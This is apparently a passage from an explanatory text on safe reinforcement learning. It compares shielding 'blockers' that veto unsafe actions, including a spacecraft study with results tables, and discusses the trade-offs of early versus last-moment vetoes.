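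The researchers train a classifier on the labels and penalize the agent for states that the classifier marks as irreversible. In a simulated maze, they needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. The classifier marked many harmless areas as irreversible, but these errors did not hurt performance because the areas were away from the route to the goal and avoiding them left the agent less to explore.

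Despite the title, the agent asks for help only when the classifier estimates that it is probably already stuck, and a human then resets the environment. On two object-handling tasks, it needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. The human doesn't have to watch constantly, and asking late is acceptable when a human can undo the result, such as a fallen mug. For a catastrophe nobody can undo, only the penalty helps, and the agent has to get stuck before it can learn where the penalty applies.

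### A spacecraft with three blockers

Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) found almost no difference between three blockers with different lookaheads in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, although the methods so far suggest that looking further ahead should prevent more violations.

The simulated spacecraft had to photograph targets on Earth at least five times, alternating between two imaging modes. It also had to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft by spinning, below 80% of their maximum speed. Every three minutes, the agent chose to use one of the imaging modes, charge the battery, or slow the wheels. A run lasted 90 decisions, or about three orbits.

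Each blocker used the same simplified model with 100 states and permitted a risk of up to 5%:

- The one-step blocker permits an action if the probability of a violation at the next step is below 5%.
- The recursive blocker also treats a state as unsafe if it has no permitted action, and repeats this until no more states qualify. This is the backward computation with some risk allowed.
- The long-horizon blocker estimates the probability of a violation over many steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour after the proposed action.

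The researchers combined the blockers with two policies, both trained without a blocker. One had learned only to take the pictures, while the other had also learned to respect the safety limits.

| Blocker | Task-only policy: violations | Task-only policy: task completed | Safety-trained policy: violations | Safety-trained policy: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 92.7% | 11.7% | 90.9% |
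| One-step | 0.4% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 85.9% |
| Recursive | 0.6% | 82.0% | 0.9% | 86.2% |
| Long-horizon | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.4% | 85.2% |

Each percentage comes from 1,000 simulated runs, so the differences between blockers amount to a few violations. Reed and colleagues attribute the similar results to an overly cautious model. For example, it includes the wheels' speed but not their direction of spin, so the blocker must assume the worst orientation. With this model, even a one-step blocker intervenes well before the real limit.

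The permitted risk supports this explanation. A 5% risk at each of 90 decisions could add up to a 99% chance of a violation, but every blocker kept the rate below 1.3%. The per-step limit alone guarantees very little, so the low rates must be due in large part to the cautious model or the policies. The study cannot show whether a longer lookahead would help with a more accurate model.

Too much caution can also make a blocker useless. Reed and colleagues report that traditional designs, which allow no risk, never found a permissible action in this model.

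### What early vetoes cost

In the spacecraft study, adding a blocker lowered task completion by 5 to 14 percentage points, but that measure includes runs that completed the task while breaking the safety limits. If only safe completions count, the task-only policy did better with the one-step blocker. Without a blocker, it violated the limits in 55.3% of runs, so it can have completed the task safely in at most 44.7%. With the one-step blocker, it completed the task safely in at least 78.8%.

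Training with a blocker had greater drawbacks. The agents received no penalty for vetoed actions and came to rely on the blocker, which replaced roughly half of their actions or more. They completed the task in only 62% to 75% of runs. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in a two-player version of the game Snake. Agents trained with a blocker performed better during training, but in most experiments they behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one. This happened even when agents were penalised for blocked actions.

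An early blocker also needs more information than a late one, because it has to predict, for example, how a car will respond to braking in states that a careful agent has never visited. Failures would provide this information, but the blocker is supposed to prevent them. Luo and Ma address this by expanding the permitted region gradually, so that their model only has to predict states close to those already visited.

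Another solution is to write the model by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a software library that builds blockers from such models and connects them to standard training programs. The blocker can treat other agents as opponents, so that its guarantee holds even for the worst they might do. The library generates the models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds. For other environments, the designer still has to describe the relevant dynamics, and the guarantee covers only what that description contains.

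Looking ahead takes time as well. Könighofer and colleagues calculate risks between the agent's decisions, such as while a service robot moves along a corridor. They cannot guarantee that the calculation will finish before the next decision, so the agent must be able to wait. They also warn that a longer lookahead makes the calculation much larger.

A blocker is more likely to raise false alarms when it has to judge a danger that is still distant, and the RESCUE replays showed how serious the consequences can be. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a similar drawback on the road, because a car has to keep the longer following distance on every journey, including the many on which nobody brakes hard.

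Early vetoes are easier to justify when the catastrophe is severe. If a false alarm loses 1 unit and a catastrophe loses 10,000, an extra early veto is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe loses only 10 units, the chance has to be more than 1 in 10.

### When a late veto is early enough

If a catastrophe is locally avoidable, there are no irrecoverable states before it, so a veto at the last step works as well as one ten steps earlier. The earlier veto can only add false alarms. The blocker needed no lookahead for the puck with strong brakes or for the paddle in the Atari version of Pong.

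A last-moment blocker also has better evidence. It only has to detect that the puck is about to enter the forbidden area, while an earlier one has to predict whether the agent will turn away in time. The last-moment blocker therefore doesn't need a model of the whole approach, and it leaves the agent more freedom to explore.

The designer has to confirm that the last-moment substitute works in the conditions the agent will meet. If the agent later moves faster, no one could tell from the blocker's earlier record that its vetoes now come too late.

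Slowing the agent can sometimes make a danger locally avoidable. The puck with weak brakes could rely on a last-moment blocker if it always moved slowly enough to stop in one step. Covering a given distance would then take about twelve times as long as at full speed.
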